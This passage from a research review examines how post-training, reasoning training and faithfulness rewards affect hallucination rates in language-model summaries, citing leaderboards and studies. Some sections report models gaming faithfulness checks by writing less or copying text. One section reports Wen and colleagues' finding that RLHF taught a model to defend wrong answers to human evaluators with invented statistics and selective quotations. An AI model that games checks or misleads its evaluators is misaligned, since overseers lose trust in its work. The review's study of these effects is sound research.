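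The change in behaviour depended on how the researchers presented a false claim:

| False claim given as | Base models follow it | Post-trained models follow it |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 65% to 87% | 22% to 37% |
| A coherent passage | 98% to 100% | 88% to 99% |

A document to be summarized is much more like the coherent passage, where post-training made little difference in two of the three model families. The drop in reliance on the prompt may therefore affect summaries less than the one-sentence tests suggest. Pandere and colleagues compared only the first and last versions of each model, so their results cannot show whether the change came from demonstrations or ratings.

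### Testing the stages on open models

The Allen Institute for AI releases separate versions of its Tülu 3 and OLMo models after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Anyone can have each version summarize the same documents and see where the hallucination rate changes. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* compared OLMo's checkpoints, but it measured which of two existing summaries each version assigned a higher probability, not how many errors each version made in its own summaries.

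Such a test would separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but it would reveal little about the effect of human ratings, because the institute had another language model judge most of the response pairs used in DPO for Tülu 3. A fall in errors at that stage would show that preferences can make a summarizer more faithful even when a model supplies most of them.

To isolate the effect of human ratings, a researcher would have to train two copies of the same supervised model further, one on human comparisons of summaries and the other on new summaries that people wrote in the same number of working hours. Both copies would need the same length limit, and human annotators would have to check a sample of summaries from each. The researcher should also tell one group of raters to put accuracy first and another to put helpfulness first, because InstructGPT's rise from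 7.8% to 17.2% could be due to the rating instructions alone.

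## Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards

Developers use automatic rewards to make models both more capable and more faithful. Because no human rates the responses, these cases help separate the two explanations for why source errors become rarer. If greater capability alone reduces these errors, training on mathematics and programming should help. If checking each summary against its source reduces them, training on mathematics should make little difference, but an automatic check should work without a human rater.

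### Rewards for correct answers

To train a *reasoning model*, a developer gives it mathematics and programming problems and lets it write a long chain of reasoning before each answer. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. This score does not depend on a source document. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the average for that problem more likely.

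Vectara compared four reasoning models on its first leaderboard with ordinary models by the same developers.

| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Hallucination rates | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3.9% and 14.3% | 88 and 77 words |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% and 16.1% | 68 and 202 words |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 1.5% and 2.4% | 78 and 73 words |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (both experimental) | 1.3% and 1.8% | 60 and 73 words |

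All four reasoning models had higher hallucination rates than the models they were compared with, but the gaps for OpenAI and Google amount to only about seven and four flagged summaries. Alibaba's QwQ wrote summaries three times as long as Qwen2.5's. At the same error rate per word, cutting them to 68 words would lower QwQ's hallucination rate to about 5.7%, so length could explain roughly four-fifths of the gap between the two models. Length explains none of the gap between DeepSeek's models, because R1's summaries were shorter than V3's.

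V3 and R1 are the most informative pair because they share a base model. But comparing them does not isolate the effect of automatic rewards, since DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on example responses and used a reward model of human preferences in R1's last stage of training.

#### What R1 adds

The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* also reports hallucination rates from the FACTS Grounding judges, taken two at a time. These were 3.1% to 4.4% for R1 and 2.0% to 3.0% for V3, which reduces the gap from more than ten points to little more than one. The order reversed for OpenAI's pair, with o1 at 0.9% to 1.4% and GPT-4o at 1.4% to 1.9%. HHEM also rated the typical R1 and V3 summaries about equally faithful, with median scores of 0.91 and 0.93, but R1's scores varied far more and many more fell below the threshold.

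In a follow-up, Vectara randomly picked 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Five annotators read both summaries of each article and found hallucinations in 46 of R1's and 19 of V3's. But 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's were benign, meaning that common knowledge or logic supported the added information. That leaves 13 harmful cases for R1 and 12 for V3.

For example, when R1 summarized a passage about the television show *Weekly Idol*, it added that the show was South Korean. When it summarized a police report about plants in "an elaborate grow house", it added that the plants were cannabis. The sample probably exaggerates the share of benign additions, because Vectara chose articles on which HHEM's verdicts differed, and HHEM is strict about such additions. Still, R1's harmful errors barely outnumbered V3's, which is striking because HHEM must have flagged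 R1 most of the time in this sample.

Benign additions also explain why the other judges measured such a small gap. On R1's 50 summaries, HHEM agreed with the annotators 88% of the time, while a language model with the FACTS prompt agreed only 17% of the time. When Vectara prompted that model to check each summary sentence by sentence, agreement rose to 78%.

Vectara then tested whether R1's reasoning caused its hallucinations. It added R1's reasoning about each article to V3's prompt and asked V3 for the summary. V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. Vectara hypothesizes that R1 is "overhelping", or adding facts that seem relevant even when the prompt tells it to use only the passage. It could only guess that something in R1's training caused this.

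*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also supports the view that R1 reads its sources well enough. It used a separate automatic checker to look for unsupported statements in summaries of XSum articles, and R1's pass rate was only slightly lower than V3's, at 80.3% against 82.8%. On FaithEval's invented passages, where the correct response is to report what the passage states, R1 was correct 60.1% of the time and V3 51.0%. R1 would not have done better than V3 on this test if it had lost the ability to use its prompt.

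R1's higher rate is therefore weak evidence against the mechanistic explanation, because that explanation's prediction was about base models and was clearest for contradictions. The higher rate does count against the simpler idea that any gain in capability makes a summarizer more faithful.

#### Longer thinking in the same model

V3 and R1 differ in their training. Many newer models have a setting for how much reasoning they generate before answering, and adjusting it does not change their training. Vectara listed several models at more than one setting.

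| Model | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.9% (minimal) | 1.4% (high) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% (off) | 4.5% (on) |
| o4-mini | 6.8% (low) | 4.6% (default), 5.1% (high) |

GPT-5 made far fewer source errors when it thought for longer, even though its summaries grew from 84 to 96 words. The difference is about 29 summaries, which is too large to be chance. Claude's two settings differ by one summary, and the differences for o4-mini are about what chance would produce. Together with V3's improvement when told to think step by step, these results suggest that thinking before summarizing does no harm and sometimes helps. If so, R1's additions come from how DeepSeek trained it.

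Models with reasoning training can still have low hallucination rates. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.8% at its high setting, one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard, although there is no version without reasoning training to compare it with. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 7.7%, about half the original rate, while its average summary grew from 77 to 139 words.

#### Results from the newer leaderboard

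On Vectara's second, harder set of documents, R1 again exceeded 10%, as did GPT-5 and several other reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6%. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), which reproduces Vectara's figures from May 2026, also lists rates above 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (10.4%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (10.6%), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (10.8%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (12.0%). The rate fell about three points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, well beyond the margin of error with 7,700 articles.

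These finished models differ from the low-scoring ones in many ways besides reasoning, so their rates are weaker evidence about the cause than the comparison of V3 with R1. The new prompt's ban on inference may also put them at a disadvantage, since training on mathematics rewards drawing conclusions that a text does not state. No one appears to have sorted the new errors into contradictions and additions, which would show whether these models behave as R1 did.

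#### When a correct answer hides a false step

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) provides no direct evidence about summaries, because none of its three tests requires the model to write one. In two of them, TruthfulQA and the Chinese HalluQA, the model answers questions without a source. In the third, part of the HaluEval collection, it picks the correct answer from two candidates.

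Li and Ng found that R1 did worse than V3 on all three benchmarks, scoring 51.8% against 70.6% on HaluEval. Yet R1 solved twice as many problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Unlike R1, o1 beat its counterpart, GPT-4o, on all three benchmarks. The largest declines were in small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's responses without reinforcement learning. One chose correctly on only 11.6% of HaluEval questions. Random guessing between two candidates would score about 50%, so many of its errors may have been failures to answer in the required format.

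They attribute this to rewarding only the final answer. If a model reaches the right answer through a false statement, training reinforces the false statement too. In 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, they traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

To correct this, they added a second reward that used HHEM-2.1 to compare each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scored 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. Training then discouraged contradicted sentences even when the final answer was right. With both rewards, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 65.2% to 89.5% on a school mathematics test. Reinforcement learning on reasoning can therefore reduce false statements if the reward checks for them.

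Two studies from 2026 reached similar conclusions, also without testing summaries. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a reward for factual accuracy that cut the hallucination rate of long answers by an average of 23.1 percentage points while making the answers 23% more detailed. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* describes a method that penalizes unfaithful reasoning steps in small models that answer questions from several sources. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B also generated only about an eighth as much text as it did with ordinary training on final answers.

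### Rewards for agreeing with the source

Researchers have also applied such checks to summaries. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a classifier that estimates whether one text *entails* another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. They started with T5, an older Google model, after fine-tuning it on XSum's BBC articles and summaries. Training then repeats a short loop:

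1. The model summarizes an article.
2. The classifier reads the article and the summary and gives a probability *P* that the article entails the summary.
3. A second calculation measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, by comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each word.
4. Training makes summaries with a higher total score more likely.

The score for a whole summary is

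(1 − α) × log *P* + α × (sum over all words of log( *p*(old) ÷ *p*(new) )),

where *p*(old) and *p*(new) are the probabilities of a word under the two versions, and α sets the weight of the drift penalty. Suppose that an article reports the end of a space mission without naming the landing site. The model first writes that the astronauts "landed in Florida", and *P* is 10%. If it changes this to "returned to Earth" and *P* rises to 90%, the first term improves by about 2.0 when α is 0.1. If the starting model would have given one of the new words a probability of 5% and the current model gives it 50%, the drift penalty is only about 0.2. The change pays off, and the loop never needs a reference summary.

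Three people then judged each of 100 summaries, rejecting any that departed even slightly from the article. For the 11-billion-parameter model, the share of judgments that rated a summary faithful rose from 27.3% to 56.6%. The share was 39.0% with α at 0.2, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, and 31.3% with ordinary fine-tuning on only the training examples that the classifier accepted.

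#### Other ways to compute the reward

In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) used a model instead of human raters for preference training. Thirteen models summarized 14,000 documents of seven kinds, from news stories to medical papers and meetings. Llama 3 70B then scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage of the key facts and conciseness. The researchers paired good summaries with worse ones of the same document and trained Llama 3 8B on 92,000 pairs with DPO to produce SummLlama3.

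The effect of training depended on the judge model and how it scored summaries. When Llama 3 8B gave each summary a single overall score, training on its scores lowered the share of faithful sentences from 90.2% to 86.8%, according to human annotators. Training on single scores from the 70B model raised the share to 94.7%. When the 70B model instead checked each sentence and each key fact, the share rose to 98.0%.

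*TrueBrief* (2026) creates preference pairs by inserting errors into good summaries. A program swaps names and other details to produce contradictions, and a language model adds unsupported information. The label is known in advance, so no judge has to find the error.

Si and colleagues' system, CANOE, trains models on question answering instead of summaries. GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question around each of a set of facts from the database Wikidata, such as the country that *Super Mario* comes from, and some passages contained deliberate falsehoods. For each question, the model writes a long answer and then a short one. A program gives it a point if the short answer matches the answer in the passage. The model then tries the question again with its own long answer in place of the passage, and earns a second point if it still gets the question right. It earns a third point for following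 the format.

The most recent system, from Huawei, rewards both faithfulness and writing quality. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first used RAGTruth's human annotations to train a version of Qwen3-4B as a reward model that marks unsupported phrases. A summary scores 1 point if the model marks nothing. Otherwise the score is negative and proportional to the share of the text marked. Only summaries with no marked phrases can earn extra points for good writing.

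#### Small trained models against larger ones

The next table compares small models trained this way with larger ones that were not. Each figure is the share of summaries judged faithful, except for Song and colleagues, where it is the share of sentences.

| Study and judge | Small model before | Small model after | Larger model without the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues, human raters | — | T5 220M: 38.3% | T5 11B: 27.3% |
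| Song and colleagues, human annotators | Llama 3 8B: 90.2% | 98.0% | Llama 3 70B: 95.3% |
| Si and colleagues, separate checker | Llama 3 8B: 64.2% | 74.4% | Llama 3 70B: 72.0% |
| Si and colleagues, separate checker | Qwen2.5 7B: 63.4% | 72.4% | Qwen2.5 72B: 71.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, their reward model | Qwen3 4B: 92.7% | 98.9% | Qwen3 8B: 95.1% |

The small trained model does better in every row, though not always by enough to be convincing. Human annotators read only 70 summaries from each of Song and colleagues' models. If these averaged four sentences, the margin of error for the lead over the 70B model would be about 3 points, slightly more than the lead itself. The improvement over the original 8B model is well outside the margin of error. The two leads over larger models in Si and colleagues' tests are also narrow, and neither small model matched GPT-4o's score of 80.7%.

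Training larger models the same way can restore part of their advantage. In Song and colleagues' automatic evaluation, the share of faithful sentences rose from 86.4% to 93.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 93.1% to 95.0% for the 70B model. *TrueBrief* also reports the largest benefits for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

Yu and colleagues reported Qwen3's hallucination rates before and after this training on the 831 documents from Vectara's first leaderboard. Before training, the rate fell with model size, from 11.1% at 1.7B to 7.3% at 4B and 4.9% at 8B. After training, the rates were 4.0%, 1.1% and 1.6%. The 1.7B model now had a slightly lower rate than the 8B model had before training, and the 8B model no longer had a lower rate than the 4B model.

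#### Shorter summaries and copied text

A model could pass a check against the source by writing less or by copying, and Roit and colleagues' main experiment shows signs of both. The average summary shrank from about 22 words to 18, and the share of its words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%. A measure close to the average length of a copied stretch rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, so the model was not copying whole phrases.

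The researchers also looked at 60 cases in which a revision during training changed the classifier's verdict, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had left out a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer. Readers evidently didn't mind, since the share of favourable judgments on whether the summary contained the important information rose from 61.6% to 78.0%. The smallest model's result is more doubtful. In a comparison of sizes, its summaries ended up half as long as the references, so its 38.3% may be due in large part to brevity.

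SummLlama3's coverage of key facts rose from 63.6% to 69.7%, so it did not improve by leaving things out. It also did not copy more, since a score for new wording stayed almost the same, at 0.691 compared with 0.696. Comparing good and bad summaries apparently taught the model more than imitating good ones. When Song and colleagues instead fine-tuned it to imitate the best summary of each document, the score for new wording fell to 0.588 and faithfulness improved less.

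An early version of Si and colleagues' method rewarded only correct short answers, and the model responded to summarization prompts with fragments copied from the document. Its quality score for long responses was 23.5 out of 100, compared with 79.7 with the full set of rewards. The faithfulness checker was useless for this version because copied fragments pass it easily.

#### Errors that the reward misses

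Roit and colleagues' classifier accepted 94.7% of the large model's summaries after training, but human raters accepted only 56.6%. Among the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 added a small detail such as a name, number or job title, and only 5 contained a contradiction. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, but the article never mentioned his job. The classifier accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it also relied on stored knowledge, and the model could not learn to avoid errors that the reward did not penalize.

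The same problem limits the *HARPO* results, because the model that supplied the reward also judged the final summaries. It detected only 61% of the RAGTruth test summaries that contained a hallucination. If training removed the errors this model detects and left the rest, which is possible, the fall from 7.3% to 1.1% would exaggerate the improvement. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also ran each experiment only once. The evidence for SummLlama3 and CANOE is firmer, because human annotators confirmed the SummLlama3 result and a separate checker confirmed the CANOE result.

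*HARPO* shows more about what happens when the reward doesn't depend on the source. Yu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B only for writing quality. Its creative-writing score rose from 17.0% to 43.4%, but its hallucination rate rose from 7.3% to 24.3%, and its summaries kept getting longer. A copy trained only to avoid hallucinations reached a rate of 0.7% but lost much of its writing ability. Training that moved gradually from creative writing to faithfulness tasks ended with a hallucination rate of 1.1%, compared with 9.6% for the reverse order.

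### What an automatic check implies about human raters

These experiments show that checking a summary against its source can lower the hallucination rate without making the model larger. This supports the rater-verification explanation's claim that such a signal works, but it doesn't show that human raters supplied the signal in the models people use. A developer could reach the same low rate without asking anyone to compare two summaries, and has good reason to try because human feedback is expensive. According to Song and colleagues, one earlier project spent more than $30,000 on detailed human feedback for 2,025 summaries.

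Most of these systems still rely on human judgment. People wrote and labelled the examples that trained Roit and colleagues' classifier, and marked the errors in RAGTruth from which *HARPO*'s reward model learned. Llama 3 70B, the judge for SummLlama3, had been trained on human preferences. In each case, people taught a model to recognize unsupported statements, and the model then checked for them on a scale that human raters could not match. CANOE relies on human judgment least, because its reward only compares an answer with a known fact, although the models it started from had already been post-trained.

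In their one direct comparison with training on human ratings, Roit and colleagues ran their method on the Reddit posts from OpenAI's 2020 summarization project and compared the results with published summaries from OpenAI's RLHF model. Their classifier rated 94.6% of the RLHF summaries as supported by the source, 94.1% of those from their own fine-tuned model, and 99.4% after they trained it with the entailment reward. A second measure, which the reward did not use, gave scores of 74.2, 74.3 and 77.6 in the same order. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's model was smaller and wrote longer summaries. OpenAI's raters had also judged overall quality, while the classifier checked only whether the source supported the summary.

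The success of these rewards is also compatible with the mechanistic explanation, because a reward has to act through the mechanisms the model already has. CANOE's results fit that explanation particularly well. CANOE trained models only on questions about short passages, yet they also made fewer source errors in summaries, as would be expected if both tasks depend on a shared ability to rely on the text in the prompt. None of these studies measured attention heads before and after training, so it is unknown whether the rewards strengthened the heads that copy from the source or weakened the influence of stored knowledge.

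## Whether human raters catch source errors

Human ratings can make a summarizer more faithful only if raters notice source errors and mark down the summaries that contain them. Giving raters the document makes this possible but doesn't ensure it, because checking a summary properly takes several minutes and a rater can finish much sooner by judging only how well it reads.

### How many errors raters notice

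Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, asked several groups of people to check the same 96 summaries of short stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words, and six OpenAI and Anthropic models wrote the summaries. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk called 97% of them faithful, freelancers hired through Upwork called 64% faithful, and the researchers themselves called 45% faithful. If the researchers were right that the other 55% were unfaithful, the crowdworkers caught at most about one in twenty of those, even though each crowdworker verdict combined the votes of four people.

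The researchers then tried more careful methods. Three freelancers labeled every sentence and explained each error they found. Three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed every disagreement, which took about ten hours. Another three freelancers judged the summaries after reading a list of possible errors from GPT-4. The researchers pooled the results, discarded false alarms from the last group, and ended up with 60 unfaithful summaries and 36 faithful ones.

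| Method | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Faithful summaries flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers, after discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The two zeros are true by definition, because the researchers accepted every error that the first two methods found.

The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence agreed closely, scoring 0.85 out of 1, yet they missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. Close agreement can therefore mean that raters overlook the same errors. They accepted one summary about a narrator who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, although in the story he lures a woman to dinner to kill her and eat her heart. Another summary had a subtler error. It said that a man turned the heroine down and called her a Karen, but his husband called her that.

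Crowdworkers also did poorly in *LongEval* (2023), where researchers had deliberately inserted errors into story summaries. Those with good records judged 62% of cases correctly, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience. Crowdworkers had trouble with news too, though most news is easier to check than stories that depend on irony. In the GPT-3 experiment, they appear to have missed about half of the flawed reference summaries. *HaRiM+* (2022) found that crowdworkers' average quality ratings in SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, looked unrelated to those of experts.

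Raters may miss errors even when the source is short. Half of the passages in Bao and colleagues' FaithBench were between 106 and 380 words, and the annotation tool highlighted the sentences most similar to any phrase the annotator selected. Even so, the annotators' first-round agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Agreement should be better on ordinary articles, since these passages were chosen to be difficult.

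#### Contradictions and additions

Raters seem to agree more about unsupported additions than about contradictions. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test had an agreement score of 0.56 on additions and 0.19 on contradictions. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) found that annotators often overlooked most kinds of error, but not additions. They were especially likely to miss a pronoun that referred to nobody in the summary.

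Part of the gap may come from how researchers calculate agreement. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) attributes its own low agreement scores mainly to the rarity of errors. Suppose two raters each flag 5% of summaries and give the same verdict on 94%. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so their score is (94 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5), or 0.37. If each rater flagged half of the summaries, the same 94% would give a score of 0.88. Contradictions could therefore score lower simply because they were less common.

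If the difference is real, training on human ratings should remove more additions than contradictions. Errors were mostly additions in the BBC summaries and mostly contradictions in HALOGEN's sample, which fits this prediction, but a change in training data could also explain the shift.

#### Errors in newer models

Errors may also become harder to notice as models improve. Subbiah and colleagues called an error hard to detect if only two of the three sentence-level annotators caught it. By this measure, 6 of the 15 unfaithful summaries from their older models were hard to detect, compared with 15 of the 20 from their newer models. But the newer models summarized different, longer stories (849 words on average, against 610), so story length could explain some of the change. If errors are becoming subtler as well as rarer, human ratings are becoming a weaker training signal.

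### Help from model-written critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether a model could help raters notice more flaws in summaries. They trained the model to write criticisms by imitating ones that people had written. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and the texts in the main experiment were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long. People wrote some of the summaries with a deliberate flaw that they tried to make hard to detect.

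Labelers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time. When shown eight model-written critiques, they found it 45% of the time. The difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Saunders and colleagues set no time limit and told the labelers to take long enough to find every possible criticism at least 90% of the time, so lack of time doesn't explain why they missed most of the planted flaws. However, they also told the labelers to read only as much of the text as they needed.

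The critiques did not make labelers much less accurate. The people who wrote the flawed summaries judged 73% of the criticisms labelers made without critiques valid, and 71% of those made with them. GPT-4's suggestions in *STORYSUMM* were more misleading, since freelancers who read them flagged 15 of the 36 faithful summaries as unfaithful. For example, they accepted GPT-4's suggestion that a character was not the victim of a curse because the curse had been aimed at her father, although she suffered under it too.

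Labelers who noticed more flaws also gave lower ratings, which supports the assumption that raters mark down what they notice. On summaries written by the model, the share with at least one criticism rose from 54% to 78% with assistance, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But most of the model's critiques pointed out missing content, and the number of criticisms about accuracy rose only modestly. Training on the assisted ratings might therefore have made the summaries more complete without making them much more faithful.

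### How much a source error lowers a rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how strongly different errors affect ratings. They collected 900 responses to three tasks: summarizing news articles, writing product descriptions from specifications and answering how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked each response for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

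A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Misrepresenting information in the request, the category closest to a source error, lowered it much less. This last estimate depends on the first group of crowdworkers' labels and would be too low if they missed many errors.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which they checked some responses themselves. They gave the model a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which crowdworkers and researchers found misrepresented information.

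| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction about tone | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers found about a third as many errors as the researchers when the tone of the responses was unchanged, and about an eighth as many when it was assertive. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each tone, so the differences between their rates for the three tones could be due to chance. The crowdworkers judged about 300 for each, and the drop in their rate of finding errors, from 8.5% to 2.6%, is too large to be due to chance. Only one of the three tasks was summarization, and the published rates combine all three.

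#### From missed errors to a weak reward

These figures allow a rough estimate of how strong a training signal would remain. Suppose that two summaries differ only in that one contains a source error. Raters who notice it choose the faithful summary 90% of the time, and raters who miss it choose at random. If a share *s* of raters notice, the faithful summary wins with probability

*p* = 0.9 × *s* + 0.5 × (1 − *s*).

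A reward model that learns this probability, *p*, exactly scores the faithful summary log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) higher than the one with the error. The difference is 2.2 if every rater notices the error, 0.54 if a third do, and 0.22 if 13% do, which is roughly the share of crowdworkers who noticed errors in assertive responses.

Even a lead of 0.22 could make a model more faithful, unless raters also reward something that offsets it, such as confident wording. Hosking and colleagues found that more assertive responses received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. If confident wording adds more than 0.22 to a response's score, a confident summary with an error will score higher than a cautious one without it. The correlation doesn't prove that tone caused the higher ratings, since better responses may sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat,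 the only model in their study trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with equal quality ratings. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

Instructions can make ratings reflect errors more. Crowdworkers' ratings depended more on specific errors when they checked the response for those errors first. This is one reason to expect different results from labelers who put accuracy first than from InstructGPT's labelers, who put helpfulness first during training.

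### Training on ratings of long passages

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the effects of training a model on an imperfect signal. The model answered questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on human answers and arguments, then trained it with reinforcement learning. They tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' responses.

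Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors, to test the results. They saw the question, both answers, the model's argument and the whole passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. They did not know whether the argument came from before or after the feedback training.

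| Measure | Reward from judgments of arguments | Reward from general preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| All decisions that were wrong | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |

The model's answers hardly became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The trained model became better at defending wrong answers, for example with invented statistics, selective quotations or internally consistent arguments. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, false approvals rose much less, which suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning in general.

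#### What the reward model could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that neither reward model received the passage. The model in training received only the beginning of it, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

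Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with the full passages, a newer Llama model and a few other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend hiding the passage from the reward model by arguing that people who are short of time cannot check a long article for every answer. On that reading, the experiment covers only the most extreme case, in which raters never open the document, and doesn't show what happens when they check it partly or carefully.

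Training worked in the corrected run, but Chandna and colleagues had restored the source passage to the reward model and the model in training at the same time. The gain could have come from the reward model consulting the source, which would support the rater-verification explanation, or from the model in training reading it, which would support the mechanistic one. The researchers also did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether false approvals would still have risen.

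One part of the original result doesn't depend on the training. Before any reinforcement learning, evaluators who had three minutes and access to a long passage made the wrong decision 41% to 43% of the time, barely better than the 50% error rate expected from guessing.

### What the length of the source should change

A passage of 5,000 tokens has about 3,750 words and takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes, so they could read about a fifth of it, whereas a rater could read a 300-word news story twice in that time. Unsupported additions also take more reading to confirm than contradictions, because a rater has to search the whole document to be sure that a detail isn't there, while one sentence of the source is enough to expose a contradiction.

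More precisely, the rater-verification explanation predicts that feedback training should remove the largest share of source errors when the document is short and the error is easy to see, and the smallest share when the document is long or technical. Suppose raters' feedback removes 60% of errors on short documents but only 15% on long ones. The next table compares this with training that removes 60% at every length, for example by teaching the model to follow the instruction.

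| Hypothetical hallucination rate | Short documents | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 40% |
| After training, if raters' checking limits the gain | 8% | 34% |
| After training, if the gain is the same at every length | 8% | 16% |

The trained model makes more errors on long documents in both cases, because the base model did too. A long document gives the model more text to search and more similar names and figures to confuse. A higher hallucination rate on long documents, such as Vectara found on its current leaderboard, is therefore not by itself evidence about raters. The share of the base model's errors that training removes at each length would be better evidence.

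#### Length without a base model

Errors do not always become more common as the source document gets longer. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had Llama 3.1 8B summarize Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4 checked the summaries sentence by sentence, and the faithfulness score varied between 79% and 87% with no trend. It was 83.3% at 1,000 tokens and 86.8% at 8,000.

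A sentence's position in the summary had a clearer effect. For articles of 8,000 tokens, a second measure of faithfulness fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Yang and colleagues link this to attention, which shifts from the article toward the model's own earlier sentences as the summary grows. Mistral 7B showed neither the shift nor a consistent decline. This fits the attention explanation, but it is a correlation across a few models.

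Yang and colleagues allowed summaries of up to 30% of the article's length, so longer articles could have longer summaries, with more sentences that might contain an error. The share of summaries with an error could therefore have risen steeply with article length, even though the share of sentences with an error did not. They tested no base models, so their study cannot show whether feedback training helped less with the longer articles.

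#### Short news, books and medical notes

Evidence about short documents is mixed. OpenAI's 2020 project used Reddit posts, which raters can read in full, and its reward model learned to reject summaries that swapped the people involved. But in the GPT-3 experiment, post-trained models were no more faithful than base models on CNN and Daily Mail articles once both had worked examples. Raters' feedback should help most on short news, so this result counts against the prediction, but only weakly. The two larger base models had almost no room to improve, and the largest Instruct model had learned by imitation.

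No study appears to compare base and post-trained models on the faithfulness of book-length summaries. *SNaC* (2022) compares crowdworkers with experts on book summaries, but it covers coherence problems, such as a character who appears without an introduction. Readers can spot these from the summary alone. Crowdworkers still disagreed about which events needed more context, and the researchers gave them a full set of expert annotations as a guide. The task would be far harder if raters also had to check each claim against a whole book.

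Medicine would be a good test case for technical sources, because clinicians can recognize errors that ordinary raters would miss. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to classify errors in summaries of medical consultations and assess the harm they could cause. The method compares successive versions of a document-generation system, which can show whether a change made the system safer, but not whether clinicians' ratings would improve a model more than laypeople's.

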